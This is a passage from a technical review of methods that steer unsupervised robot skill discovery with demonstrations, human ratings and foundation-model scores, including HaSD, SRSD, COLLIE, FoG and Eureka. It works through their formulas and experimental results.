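the probability of each action at time t given frames from before and after it. A policy has the harder job of choosing an action from the frames so far, π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ). Someone who sees a menu open in the next frame can infer that the player pressed the menu key, while someone who sees only the earlier frames has to guess the player's plans.

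The team trained this model on 1,962 hours of the paid play. On play held back for testing, it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video and then trained a policy by minimising

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

with the estimated actions in place of real ones. Paying people to play for 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million at the same rate. Baker and colleagues estimate that $2,000 of paid play, or 100 hours, would have been enough to obtain most of their results.

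The saving is large, but the policy performed much worse than the hired contractors, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play compared with their 5.44. It learned to make diamond tools only after further training by reinforcement learning, which needed the reward that demonstrations might have replaced. Some of the cost also moved from people to machines, since training the policy took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

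Minecraft is also an unusually favourable case, because the videos show the same game, on the same kind of screen, that the agent later uses. Even so, the team discarded about 200,000 of the 270,000 hours they found, for example because a streamer's face covered part of the picture or the video showed another version of the game. Videos of people walking or cooking differ far more from a robot's own view than the Minecraft videos do from the agent's. DoDont would have the same problem, because its network has to apply what it learned from the clips to images of the robot.

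For NetHack, the bot's games could supply the labelled examples for an inverse dynamics model, but the bot may not reach the situations that skilled players do. Baker and colleagues relied on paid humans partly because people see most of the relevant parts of the game.

### Motion capture and handheld grippers

Motion capture avoids the control problem because people demonstrate with their own bodies. RGSD guided its humanoid with less than two minutes of such recordings, so the difficulty Yang and colleagues had does not apply to every kind of humanoid demonstration. However, RGSD's agent received detailed body measurements, while Yang and colleagues' agent received images.

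Motion capture could perhaps supply DoDont's clips as well. Since DoDont doesn't use actions, someone could put the simulated humanoid in each recorded pose and render the sequence as a video, without first training an agent that can run. The main risk is that the network might learn to tell wanted clips from unwanted ones by a visual fault in these videos, such as feet sliding along the floor.

This route favours robots shaped like people, and Rho and colleagues' warning about the cost of varied motions still applies.

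For robot arms, a handheld tool is a cheaper way to collect demonstrations. A person picks things up with a grabber fitted with a camera, and a robot later uses the same tool, so nobody has to transport a robot to record the data. In a comparison by Khazatsky and colleagues, Dobb-E, a collection made this way, has 5,600 episodes across 216 scenes. No earlier single collection made with robots in that comparison covers more than 24 scenes.

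DROID later covered 564 scenes using real robots, and its episodes include 86 kinds of action, compared with six in Dobb-E. Khazatsky and colleagues also point out that a handheld tool's camera captures only what is in front of the wrist, and that a human arm can make movements a robot arm may be unable to repeat. Handheld tools reduce the cost of teaching an arm to handle objects, but they don't help teach a simulated cheetah to run.

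### Rules in place of recordings

Rho and colleagues avoid the cost of recordings by having simulated robots compete against earlier versions of themselves. One policy chooses among five or six skills and another carries them out, and a humanoid learned to box this way. People could then select the learned skills with a keyboard for new tasks, such as moving through a maze or pushing a cube, without further training.

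People choose a game and write its rules and rewards, and the robot practices in 4,096 simulations running at once. But people lose much of their control over what the robot learns. A boxing match rewards whatever helps to land a punch, and someone who wants a humanoid to carry a glass of water steadily would have to invent a game that requires steadiness to win.

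## Guidance from human ratings and labels

Ratings suit behaviour that people can recognise but not perform, since the agent supplies the behaviour and the person only judges it. Researchers use the term "human in the loop" when people give these judgements while the agent trains, which lets them react to dangers that nobody foresaw.

Human feedback is limited because people can judge only what the agent has already done. If the cheetah never runs, nobody can approve of running. Early in training, there is little coherent behaviour to judge. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore train their method, HaSD, on the diversity reward alone before asking for ratings. Luan and colleagues' method, COLLIE, also lets the agent practise first.

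In HaSD, the rater picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. In SRSD, a later method from the same team, the rater names the kind of behaviour. In COLLIE, the rater grades a single piece of behaviour as good, neutral or bad.

### From comparisons to a reward

For a comparison, the rater looks at two *segments*, which are short stretches of the agent's behaviour (25 steps each in HaSD's simplest environment). The rater's choice is a preference label. To turn such choices into a reward, HaSD uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the rater has a hidden reward r̂(s, a) for each step and compares the sums over the two segments. The probability of preferring segment 1 is

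P[σ¹ ≻ σ²] = exp(Σₜ r̂(s¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) / [ exp(Σₜ r̂(s¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) + exp(Σₜ r̂(s²ₜ, a²ₜ)) ].

Suppose the rewards in the first segment sum to 2 and those in the second sum to 1. The chance of preferring the first is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. With sums of 2 and 1.9 it is 52%, and with sums of 5 and 1 it is 98%.

The reward model serves as r̂. Training makes the rater's answers more likely under the model by minimising −log P for each one. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first segment and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. An answer to which the model assigned a low probability therefore changes the network more.

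Adding the same amount to both reward sums leaves the 73% preference probability unchanged, so comparisons show which behaviour is better but not whether either is acceptable. A rater who sees two cheetahs rolling still has to choose one. This matters little in HaSD, which adds r̂ to the diversity reward, because adding a constant to every step doesn't change how policies rank when all episodes have the same length. It would matter in the multiplied form, where a signal of 0 has to mean that the behaviour gets no reward.

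The model also assumes that the judgement of a segment is the sum of the judgements of its steps. When Hussonnois and colleagues tested a preference for L-shaped paths, they had to give the agent and the reward model the last three positions at once, because a single position cannot show a corner.

Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained deep reinforcement-learning agents using a reward model learned from people's comparisons. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons needed by letting the agent explore before requesting any and by reusing its past experience. HaSD uses PEBBLE's reward-learning method, but its reward model must evaluate a whole repertoire of skills.

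### Good destinations and bad routes

The team's first method, *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (CDP; Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023), used comparisons to choose which states the skills should reach. It rescaled the reward model's output to between 0 and 1 and kept the states that scored above a threshold. It then divided this preferred region into areas and trained each skill to reach one of them.

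The reward model's features could also determine what the agent varied. In one experiment, a simulated rater preferred a cheetah to move backward. Measuring diversity in the raw joint positions and speeds produced no relevant skills. When the team measured diversity in the features learned in the reward model's last hidden layer, the cheetah moved backward at a range of speeds. Those speeds varied most with a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold kept the skills closer to the rater's preference but made them more alike.

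CDP does not control how the agent gets to the preferred region. In later tests in a room with hazardous areas, Hussonnois and colleagues found that the agent picked safe destinations but reached some of them in ways the rater would not want. HaSD therefore scores every step along the path with r_skill + β · r_human.

The main test uses a round room with four hazardous areas. A program simulates the human rater, using a hidden reward function that favours paths that go far from the centre and avoid the hazards. After training, a separate controller has to reach random goals by choosing a skill at each step, without being given the hazards' locations.

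| Skills the controller uses | Goals reached | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD, the unguided method under HaSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL, guided by comparisons | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| SMERL, given the true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| DIAYN, unguided | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD reduces the safety cost by 44%, while the share of goals reached falls by one percentage point. Since the controller has no information about hazards, the reduction in safety cost must come from the skills. SMERL with comparisons is even safer, but its skills cover less of the room and cannot reach almost a third of the goals.

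A cost of 6.7 is far from zero, and the simulated rater's formula may partly explain it. The formula sums the distance from the start and the length of the latest step, then subtracts 1 if that step is in a hazard. A path that crosses a hazard quickly and travels far can therefore score higher than a safe path that stays near the centre. In a later test with simulated robots, the team raised the penalty to 100.

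The weight β is 0.2 in all these experiments. Trying other values would normally require retraining and collecting more ratings, so the team also trained a version that takes β as an input, using five values from 0 to 1 during training. A user can then choose the balance between diversity and human approval after training. This worked for values between those five but not for values outside their range.

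Results on robots depended on LSD, the unguided method that HaSD builds on. In the room with hazards, LSD failed to learn useful movement with a car, a four-legged robot and an ant-like robot, so HaSD had to rely mostly on the reward model. In another room, where the simulated rater preferred paths that pushed a box a long way, all five robots moved the box over more of the floor with HaSD than with LSD. Guidance increased useful variety here because LSD rewards changes in the state generally and does not single out the box.

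These benefits require many labels. In the round room, HaSD with only 40 comparisons respected the rater's preferences no better than unguided LSD. Hussonnois and colleagues expect skill discovery to need more labels than ordinary preference learning, because training is long and there are many behaviours to judge.

### Asking what kind of behaviour it is

Comparisons become awkward when a person wants several kinds of behaviour. Someone who wants a robot to learn both running and kicking has no good answer when asked which is better, and the robot may end up learning only different ways of running forward. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) replaces comparisons with labels. The rater either marks a single segment as irrelevant or names the kind of behaviour it shows.

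Their method, SRSD, trains a network q on these labels. The predicted probability that a segment σ belongs to category c is

p(c|σ) = exp(Σₜ q(c|sₜ, aₜ)) / Σⱼ exp(Σₜ q(cⱼ|sₜ, aₜ)).

This has the same form as Bradley–Terry, but it gives the probability of each category for one segment rather than the probability that a rater prefers one of two segments. Part of each skill vector z specifies the skill's intended category, and the agent's extra reward at each step is the logarithm of that category's predicted probability. If the predicted probability of running is 0.9, a running skill receives log 0.9 = −0.11. A kicking skill receives −3.0 for a step whose predicted probability of kicking is only 0.05. Every category gets an equal share of the skill vectors, so the agent can't concentrate on the easiest one.

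SRSD adds this reward to a diversity reward and an exploration reward. The weight on this reward rises from 0 to 1 as the labels come in.

### Do categories really make better use of a rater's time?

Hussonnois and colleagues calculate how often a category label is informative. Let |C| be the number of categories, including "irrelevant", and let p be the probability that a random segment is irrelevant. They assume that the wanted categories are equally common. A label counts as informative whenever the segment is relevant, which has probability 1 − p regardless of the number of categories, so it is O(1) in |C|.

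For a comparison, they first pick one wanted category, such as running. The comparison counts as informative if the first segment shows running and the second does not. The chance that a segment shows running is q = (1 − p) / (|C| − 1), so the chance of an informative comparison is q(1 − q). This shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/|C|, which is written O(1/|C|). If half of all segments are irrelevant, the formulas give these values:

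| Wanted categories | Informative category labels | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 19% |
| 4 | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 50% | 6% |
| 16 | 50% | 3% |

The calculation counts a label if it concerns any wanted category, but counts a comparison only if it concerns the one picked beforehand, running. If labels also had to concern running, their chance would be q, which shrinks just as fast. If a comparison could instead concern whichever categories its two segments showed, it would need only two segments of different kinds, which would occur 69% of the time with four wanted categories and 73% with 16.

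A better argument for the same conclusion is that a comparison has two possible answers, so it can convey at most one bit of information, while a choice among 17 categories can convey up to about four. The rater also has to look at only one segment to choose a category. But the information advantage grows with the logarithm of the number of categories, far more slowly than the gap in the table.

1 − p can also be small, which the O(1) result does not show. When the team chose segments at random, only 15% of the labels for a four-legged robot and 2% of those for a one-legged hopping robot were for wanted behaviours. They therefore used the network to sort candidate segments first, discarded those it predicted to be irrelevant, and drew evenly from the rest. More than half of the labels were then for wanted behaviours on every robot, with a high of 79% on a two-legged walker. However, the network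 might mistake a newly learned wanted behaviour for an irrelevant one, and the rater would then seldom see it and could not correct the mistake.

The experiments are more convincing than the proof. The team divided a room into 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 desired sectors and treated each sector as a category. They adapted HaSD to handle several categories and gave each method up to 1,400 labels. With four or more categories, HaSD's skills covered the sectors much less well, while SRSD's skills spread over all of them more consistently.

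On four simulated robots with four desired behaviours each, SRSD was more likely than not to beat each method it was compared with. Its lead over HaSD was statistically clear only after both were trained further on the test tasks. Its lead over unguided methods should be discounted somewhat, because the desired behaviours were the test tasks themselves and the simulated rater used the test rewards.

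The team also cut SRSD's budget from 1,400 labels to 400, 100 and 40. Its scores before further training fell with the budget, but with 40 labels it still beat ComSD, an unguided method. This looks much better than HaSD's result with 40 comparisons, but the robots, measures and underlying diversity rewards differed too, so the gap may not be due to asking for labels instead of comparisons.

### Spreading a few grades over the map

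Luan and colleagues do without a reward model altogether, because a network trained on a few dozen labels can easily overfit. In COLLIE, the rater grades a segment of 20 states, and every state in it receives the grade. The method then scores any other state by its distance to graded states on METRA's map φ. For each grade i, it finds

dᵢ(s) = the smallest ‖φ(s₀) − φ(s)‖ over all states s₀ with grade i,

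and combines the three distances into the guidance signal

w(s) = ( 0·e^(−d_bad) + 1·e^(−d_neutral) + 2·e^(−d_good) ) / ( e^(−d_bad) + e^(−d_neutral) + e^(−d_good) ).

If a state is a distance of 0.5 from the nearest good state, 1 from the nearest neutral one and 3 from the nearest bad one, then w = 1.54, and METRA's reward for leaving that state grows by about half. If the distances to the good and bad states are swapped, w = 0.46.

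Spreading grades across the map works only if neighbouring states should get the same grade. Luan and colleagues argue that successive states usually should, and that METRA keeps successive states close together. This argument shows that states close in time are close on the map, but COLLIE needs states close on the map to be alike. For example, a map that placed every state at the same point would satisfy METRA's limit on the distance between successive states but be useless for spreading grades.

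METRA's reward discourages such a collapse by pushing states apart, but only in the features that the map represents. If the map represents position on the floor, a standing robot and a fallen one in the same place can be close together on it. Luan and colleagues use almost the same example to explain why distances between raw states are unsuitable.

They tested the map by replacing METRA's notion of distance with Euclidean distance between states. They measured safe coverage, which adds one for each safe patch of ground that the skills reach and subtracts one for each unsafe patch. Safe coverage fell from 216 to 104 on a task where a cheetah should not flip. But the replacement also changes how the agent learns skills. Without guidance, METRA scored 187 on this task and its Euclidean counterpart scored 71, a gap of about the same size. The test therefore does not show how much the map helps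 to spread the grades.

Another test supports multiplying over adding. When Luan and colleagues added w to METRA's reward instead of multiplying, safe coverage fell from 1,149 to 354 on the Ant, a four-legged robot that had to avoid four holes. They report only one weight for the added signal, so adding might have done better with a different weight.

### Choosing what to grade, and what the error bound covers

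With so few grades, it matters which segments the rater sees. COLLIE favours segments that are unlike anything graded so far. It gives each candidate the score

I(σ) = Σ_{s∈σ} log( 1 + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖s − s⁽ʲ⁾‖ ),

where s⁽¹⁾ to s⁽ᵏ⁾ are the k graded states nearest to s, with k = 5. From 50 candidates, the rater receives the five with the highest scores. The distances here are between raw states, since the map may be too undeveloped early in training.

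On the Ant with holes, this rule gave a safe coverage of 1,149, compared with 1,034 for choosing the segments whose grade was most uncertain and 634 for choosing segments at random. When the Ant had to stay inside a circle, choosing by uncertainty did far worse, scoring −80 against the rule's 330. Luan and colleagues attribute the uncertainty method's failures to neglecting unexplored areas.

They also prove a limit on how often the nearest graded state gives the wrong grade:

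P(wrong grade) ≤ 2P* − (3/2)(P*)².

P* is the *Bayes error*, the error rate of the best possible guess from the state alone. It is above zero if raters would sometimes grade the same state differently. With P* = 0.1, the limit is 18.5%, so using the nearest neighbour nearly doubles the unavoidable error at worst.

The proof assumes an unlimited number of independently drawn graded states. COLLIE normally has 40 graded segments of 20 consecutive states each, 800 states in total, and it chooses the segments deliberately. The proof also assumes that, as grades accumulate, the nearest graded state becomes practically identical to the state being evaluated. On a two-dimensional map, the robot's posture can still differ between a state and its nearest graded neighbor. The bound therefore offers some reassurance about COLLIE with unlimited labels, but very little about COLLIE with its usual 40.

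For an Ant that should go north, safe coverage fell from 1,333 with 40 labels to 1,036 with 20 and 801 with 10. The standard deviation across five runs rose from 129 to 654, so the outcome with 10 labels depended heavily on luck.

Even perfect ratings would leave some areas unexplored. When Luan and colleagues supplied an ideal hand-made w, the Ant still did not visit the areas behind the holes. However the states are rated, METRA's reward still favours continuing in the skill's direction after passing an obstacle.

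### Programs in place of raters

Nearly all the results above come from simulated raters, which make experiments repeatable and can supply the many thousands of answers needed to vary the method, the budget and the random seed. But a simulated rater needs a formula to compute its answers, so the tests use intentions that somebody could already write down, such as going north or staying out of a circle. Ratings should be most useful for qualities that people recognise but cannot put into a formula, and experiments with simulated raters cannot test that.

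People also make more mistakes when the two segments are closer in score. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) found this in *S-EPOA* by having people watch pairs of videos and choose the better one, for instance the cheetah that ran faster, then comparing their choices with the true reward. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, since it gives only a 52% chance of choosing the better segment when the reward sums are 2 and 1.9. A simulated rater that always picks the higher sum doesn't make these mistakes.

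People are least reliable when they compare segments with similar true scores, which is a problem for methods that look for informative questions. PEBBLE, for example, can train several reward models and ask about the pairs on which they disagree most. Mu and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that this disagreement is greatest when the true scores are close. They instead use skill discovery to make comparisons easier, asking the rater to compare segments from different skills whose expected rewards are far apart. With a simulated rater that answered close pairs at random, this method beat earlier preference methods on most tasks.

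Luan and colleagues say they grade single segments because of this difficulty. Some segments are also hard to grade, so they tried random grades in a narrow band around the edge of the safe area. Safe coverage fell from 1,333 to 1,084 on one task and hardly changed on another. They did not test mistakes far from the edge, where one wrong grade would affect every state nearest to it.

Hussonnois and colleagues tested SRSD with wrong labels of any kind. It performed only slightly worse when 10% of the labels were wrong, but its skills were much worse when more than half were.

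All three methods also had a small trial with people.

| Method | Labels from people | Who gave them | What they judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 1,400 comparisons | The paper's authors | Pictures of paths in a room | Similar to the simulated rater, with more noise |
| SRSD | 400 category labels | The paper's authors | Pictures of paths in a room | Skills looked much the same |
| COLLIE | 40 grades in each of five runs | People whom the paper does not identify | Drawings of the Ant's paths | Safe coverage of 361, against 362 |

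In every trial, the raters looked at a line on a plan and never watched a robot move or judged its posture. The trials therefore don't show how well the methods would work for someone who doesn't want the robot to roll. HaSD and SRSD also come from researchers who knew what the simulated rater was meant to prefer, and outsiders might read the same instructions differently.

HaSD was also tested without live human feedback. Its authors labelled paths from earlier runs, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the model in their place while the agent learned. They therefore could not respond to anything new the agent did, although they claim that responding to unforeseen behaviour is the advantage of human feedback over demonstrations.

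In the SRSD trial, the authors labelled behaviour during training, which took about 20 minutes in all. Their labels disagreed with the simulated rater's 30% of the time, partly because the simulated rater rejected paths that ended just outside a wanted sector, while people often accepted them. If the purpose is to learn what people want, the simulated rater was wrong in those cases.

Some of the disagreement comes from randomness in SRSD's simulated rater, which is more likely to call a segment relevant the more reward it earns. If a segment has an even chance of being called relevant, two answers from the simulated rater would differ half the time. The 30% disagreement is therefore not an error rate for human raters. The skills came out much the same despite it, perhaps because the disputed paths lay near the edges of sectors, where a wrong label has little effect. Borderline cases may be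 much more common with a behaviour such as running.

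## Guidance from scores produced by a foundation model

A person can judge only a small sample of what an agent does. Luan and colleagues had only 40 grades to guide a whole training run. A foundation model can cover every state the agent reaches, either by processing each one or by writing a rule that a computer applies. In FoG, the method of Yang and colleagues, a language model writes a rule when the agent's state is a list of numbers. When the state is a camera image, a vision-language model compares the image with text. In both versions, the guidance signal w(s′) multiplies METRA's reward. It is 1 if the new state s′ is desirable and α if it isn't, where 0 ≤ α < 1. Yang and colleagues set α to 0 in their main experiments.

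### A rule written once

To stop the cheetah from rolling, Yang and colleagues described the task, state and actions to chatbots (ChatGPT and Claude) and asked for a Python function that checks whether the cheetah has flipped over. The function reads the second number in the state as the angle of the cheetah's front tip and takes its absolute value, so that tipping forward and tipping backward count alike. It returns 1 if the result is larger than π/2 radians (90 degrees) and 0 otherwise.

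An angle of 0.4 (23 degrees) therefore returns 0, and an angle of 2.0 (115 degrees) returns 1. Multiplying METRA's reward by this output would reward the cheetah only while it was upside down, so someone has to swap the 0 and the 1 before training.

The rule's behavior after a complete roll is less obvious. If the simulator keeps counting past a full turn, a cheetah that has rolled once and landed on its feet has an angle of 6.28 radians, and the rule scores it as flipped until it rolls back. That would suit this intention, although nobody requested that behavior.

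With this rule, the guided cheetah learned not to roll, while METRA's cheetah rolled more than half the time. For the Ant, the model wrote a similar function that checks whether the robot's north–south coordinate is above zero, and the Ant learned to go north. Once the model has written the function, training doesn't need to call the model again.

Neither test is hard for a language model, though. It has to find the right number in a documented list and choose an obvious threshold, which a programmer could do in a few minutes. These results show that the model can replace a programmer when the rule is easy to write, but people most need help with rules that are difficult to specify.

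### When the generated code is the whole reward

A yes-or-no rule is enough for FoG because METRA already rewards the agent for moving. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 the harder job of writing the entire reward for a task.

Ma and colleagues give GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. They train an agent with each one and measure how well it does the task, using a separate *fitness function* that comes with the task. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate, with a text summary of how each component of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions. Each search lasts five rounds and each task gets five searches, so a task can involve up to 400 candidate rewards.

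The revisions are needed because a full reward has many parts that can be wrong. One of Eureka's rewards, for turning an object in a robot hand, adds 0.5 times a rotation term to 0.3 times a distance term and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty based on how fast the object spins. The model has to choose the right terms, mathematical forms and weights, while FoG's rule for the cheetah has one threshold. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the summary, the average result on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

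Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The figure seems to include ties, since in the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one set and 15 of 20 in the other), which is 83%. The result is still strong, because the training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards.

Eureka's loop depends on a fitness function, which unsupervised skill discovery lacks. For the cheetah, a fitness function that counted flips would need the same angle test that the model writes for FoG. People also may not prefer the agent with the highest fitness score. Ma and colleagues had someone describe what was wrong with a running humanoid after each round, and GPT-4 used the descriptions to revise the reward. The resulting humanoid ran a little slower than the one with the best fitness score,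 but a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, guard against a language model's first fitness function being a bad one, without needing a human to write one. They use an evolutionary algorithm that collects many different ways of doing one task, such as grasping a mug. A language model writes a test of success, three alternative fitness functions and a set of diversity measures. Each diversity measure combines a quantity, such as the gripper's position, with a moment at which to record it. The algorithm runs a short trial with each fitness function and keeps the one that led to the most successes.

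On four simulated robot-arm tasks, this method found more successful solutions on average than either asking the model for a single set of functions or using functions written by experts. Garrabé and colleagues expect the expert-written functions to produce more useful variety in longer runs. The solutions are very simple, each consisting of a starting position for the gripper and one straight movement. The model writes the test of success only once, so a mistake there would affect every later choice.

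All this code needs named quantities, such as an angle or a gripper position. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tried to generate reward code for agents that see only images. With GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the code scored 0% without an expert demonstration and 79% with one. Reward code for image-based agents can therefore still require the demonstrations that the language model was supposed to replace.

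### Comparing an image with two sentences

FoG's image version uses CLIP instead of code. CLIP is a vision-language model trained to match images with text. It turns an image or a sentence into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, and gives similar embeddings to an image and a sentence that describes it. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

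For the cheetah, the wanted sentence is "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and the unwanted one is "The simulated two-leg robot flips over". If E_s is the embedding of the image, and E₊ and E₋ are the embeddings of the wanted and unwanted sentences, then

w(s) = 1 if cos(E_s, E₊) > cos(E_s, E₋), and α otherwise.

Yang and colleagues also tried a graded score, which uses the similarities without turning them into a yes or no:

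w(s) = e^cos(E_s, E₊) / ( e^cos(E_s, E₊) + e^cos(E_s, E₋) ).

This table compares the two with invented similarities and α = 0.

| Image | Similarity to "stands normally" | Similarity to "flips over" | Yes-or-no score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright cheetah | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.507 |
| Upside-down cheetah | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.493 |
| Cheetah halfway over | 0.241 | 0.240 | 1 | 0.500 |

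With the yes-or-no score, a difference of 0.03 in similarity can decide whether the agent gets full reward or none. The graded score gives an upside-down cheetah 97% of what it gives an upright one, so the agent is left with roughly half of METRA's reward and almost no guidance. Such close similarities would explain why Yang and colleagues found that the graded score performed poorly.

That weakness comes from this formula, not from graded scores in general. Multiplying both similarities by 100 before applying the formula would give about 0.95 for the upright cheetah, 0.05 for the upside-down one, and 0.52 for the doubtful image in the last row, which the yes-or-no score treats as perfectly good.

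Since w depends only on which sentence is closer, the unwanted sentence matters as much as the wanted one, and even an image that resembles neither will be closer to one of them. What the person wants must also be visible in the image. An image of the cheetah doesn't show which way is left, so to keep the cheetah out of one area, Yang and colleagues wrote sentences about the colour of the floor, such as "The underneath plane is Yellow-Orange". The cheetah then strongly preferred the safe side. However, a person had already worked out that colour indicates position, and the floor had already been painted for METRA.

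Mistakes are easier to find in a coded rule than in CLIP's scores. A programmer can see that the printed cheetah function returns its values the wrong way round, and can fix it before training starts. Nobody can find CLIP's mistakes by reading its millions of parameters, so Yang and colleagues had to plot its scores over recorded episodes. But CLIP can score qualities that no single number in the state captures, such as "twisted", the posture that most of their human judges recognised in FoG's humanoid.

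### How strict the score should be

With α = 0, a rolling cheetah receives no reward or penalty. With α = 0.1, each rolling step receives a tenth of the reward or penalty it would otherwise get, so 0.6 becomes 0.06.

A simple calculation shows what a higher α permits. Suppose that rolling moves the cheetah v_roll units per step on METRA's map and running moves it v_run. Rolling then earns α · v_roll per step and running earns v_run, so rolling pays better whenever

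v_roll / v_run > 1/α.

| α | Rolling pays better if it is |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 0.1 | More than 10 times as fast as running |
| 0.5 | More than twice as fast |
| 0.8 | More than 1.25 times as fast |

Yang and colleagues tested values of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 on the camera-based cheetah, and it flipped more often at the higher values, as this would predict.

The Quadruped, by contrast, behaved better when the score was more lenient. With α = 0, it flipped less than 20% of the time but almost always stayed near its starting point. With α = 0.1, it explored much more widely and stopped flipping altogether.

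Yang and colleagues attribute this to exploration. The likely mechanism is that a four-legged robot spends much of its early training on its back or side, where α = 0 gives every movement the same reward, so it learns little about how to travel. With α = 0.1, it gets a weak reward for travelling in any posture and ten times as much for travelling upright, so it still has a strong incentive to stay upright once it can move well.

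So α has to be chosen for each robot. The cheetah did well with α = 0 but the Quadruped didn't, and the only way to find this out is to train the robot and measure how often it flips and how far it goes.

### How a noisy score can still guide

CLIP's scores follow the right trend but fluctuate. In one episode, the cheetah turned upside down at step 50 and its scores stayed low from then on. When the Quadruped moved diagonally, its scores stayed high in one kind of episode and gradually fell in the other, and they were very noisy in both.

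Yang and colleagues tested how much noise FoG could tolerate by reversing each score with probability b during training, turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The cheetah flipped more as b rose, but its state coverage was 29 at every tested value of b except 0.5, where it was 26.7.

These results follow from multiplying the METRA reward by the score. With α = 0, a desirable state has an average score of 1 − b and an undesirable one has an average score of b. On average, random reversals therefore have the same effect as raising α to b/(1 − b), except that they also shrink the whole reward. At b = 0.1 the equivalent α is 0.11, so upright movement is still worth nine times as much as rolling. At b = 0.5 it is 1, so the score carries no information and the agent is in effect training on half the usual METRA reward. Coverage persists even then because METRA explores well without guidance.

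Yang and colleagues trained an agent with CLIP's graded score as its entire reward, and it learned only to hold static postures. They take this as evidence that the scores are too noisy to optimise directly.

The experiment alone can't establish that, because even with a perfect score the agent would probably have stood still. CLIP scores one image at a time, and a robot frozen in a running pose can match "is running normally" as well as one that is running. The agent had neither a clean score nor an incentive to move, and only METRA's reward provides that incentive.

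Other work gives better evidence that the noise matters. Klissarov and colleagues compared four ways of getting a complete reward from a foundation model, using web tasks, Wordle, NetHack and robot-arm tasks. Rewards based on similarity between embeddings did worst. Müller and Kudenko describe these rewards as very noisy and often poorly aligned with the designer's intent.

The reversal test probably makes FoG look more robust than it is. Random reversals are independent, so they average out over thousands of visits to similar states, whereas CLIP repeats its errors because it always gives the same image the same score. If CLIP scores some upside-down posture as standing normally, the agent receives full reward for that posture every time, and training will favour it. Errors on 10% of images would do little harm if they were spread evenly, but the same number concentrated on one way of rolling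 could make the agent start rolling again.

Yang and colleagues also tested how often CLIP needs to run. It scores every Nth image, and the states in between are given the latest score. Their main experiments use N = 2, so CLIP scores 100 images in a 200-step cheetah episode. The cheetah flipped less with smaller N, but N = 10 and N = 20 gave about the same result. They suggest that the cheetah's posture changes smoothly enough that an old score stays roughly right. Old scores might be less accurate in a fast manipulation task.

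### Two intentions at once, and the kitchen

Yang and colleagues combined several intentions by giving each its own pair of sentences and setting w to 1 only if the image was closer to the wanted sentence in every pair. They tried this with a cheetah that should not flip and should stay out of the area on the right. It stopped flipping but did not avoid the right side at all. They report that agents with several intentions may satisfy one and ignore the rest, or ignore all of them and not move.

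Their explanation is that several conditions restrict exploration too much. The rule gives no partial credit. With α = 0, an upright cheetah on the wrong side scores 0, the same as a rolling cheetah on the wrong side, so correcting one fault doesn't raise the score until the other is corrected too. Errors also accumulate with each added condition. If CLIP were right about each of two conditions 80% of the time, independently, a state that satisfied both would score 1 only 64% of the time.

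But a shortage of reward doesn't fully explain why the cheetah travels into the forbidden area, where the score should be zero. CLIP may have misclassified the floor colour more often when its sentences were about yellow, orange, green and blue ground and the cheetah was also moving fast, or training may have settled early on skills that met only the posture condition. The one published trial can't distinguish between these explanations. A gentler combination, such as multiplying two separate scores with α = 0.1 each, might work better, since one fault would give 0.1 and two would give 0.01.

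Yang and colleagues also trained FoG in the simulated kitchen, with intentions such as "robotic arm is stretched" and "robotic arm is on the right of the scene". The arm's movements shifted towards different areas as the sentences changed, but they found no way to use the resulting skills to do the kitchen tasks better. This is unsurprising, because the sentences describe the arm and mention none of the objects it is meant to handle. It is still unclear whether sentences about the objects would have helped, and whether CLIP could match them accurately to small images.

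### Defining variety with descriptions

A foundation model can also change how the variety of an agent's skills is measured. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can cover many states without learning meaningfully different behaviours, because a robot arm can move in countless ways without doing anything useful. The paper's method, LGSD, has a language model describe each state and treats two states as far apart if their descriptions differ in meaning.

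The process starts with a hand-written program that turns the numbers in a state into a sentence. GPT-4 Turbo reads this sentence together with a prompt from the user and writes a description. Another model turns the description into an embedding e(s), and the distance between two states is

d_lang(s, s′) = 1 − cos(e(s), e(s′)).

LGSD replaces METRA's limit of one unit per step with

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ d_lang(s, s′),

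and leaves METRA's reward as it was. A step that does not change the description has a distance of zero, so it earns nothing. The user can therefore steer the agent by telling the language model what to mention and what to ignore.

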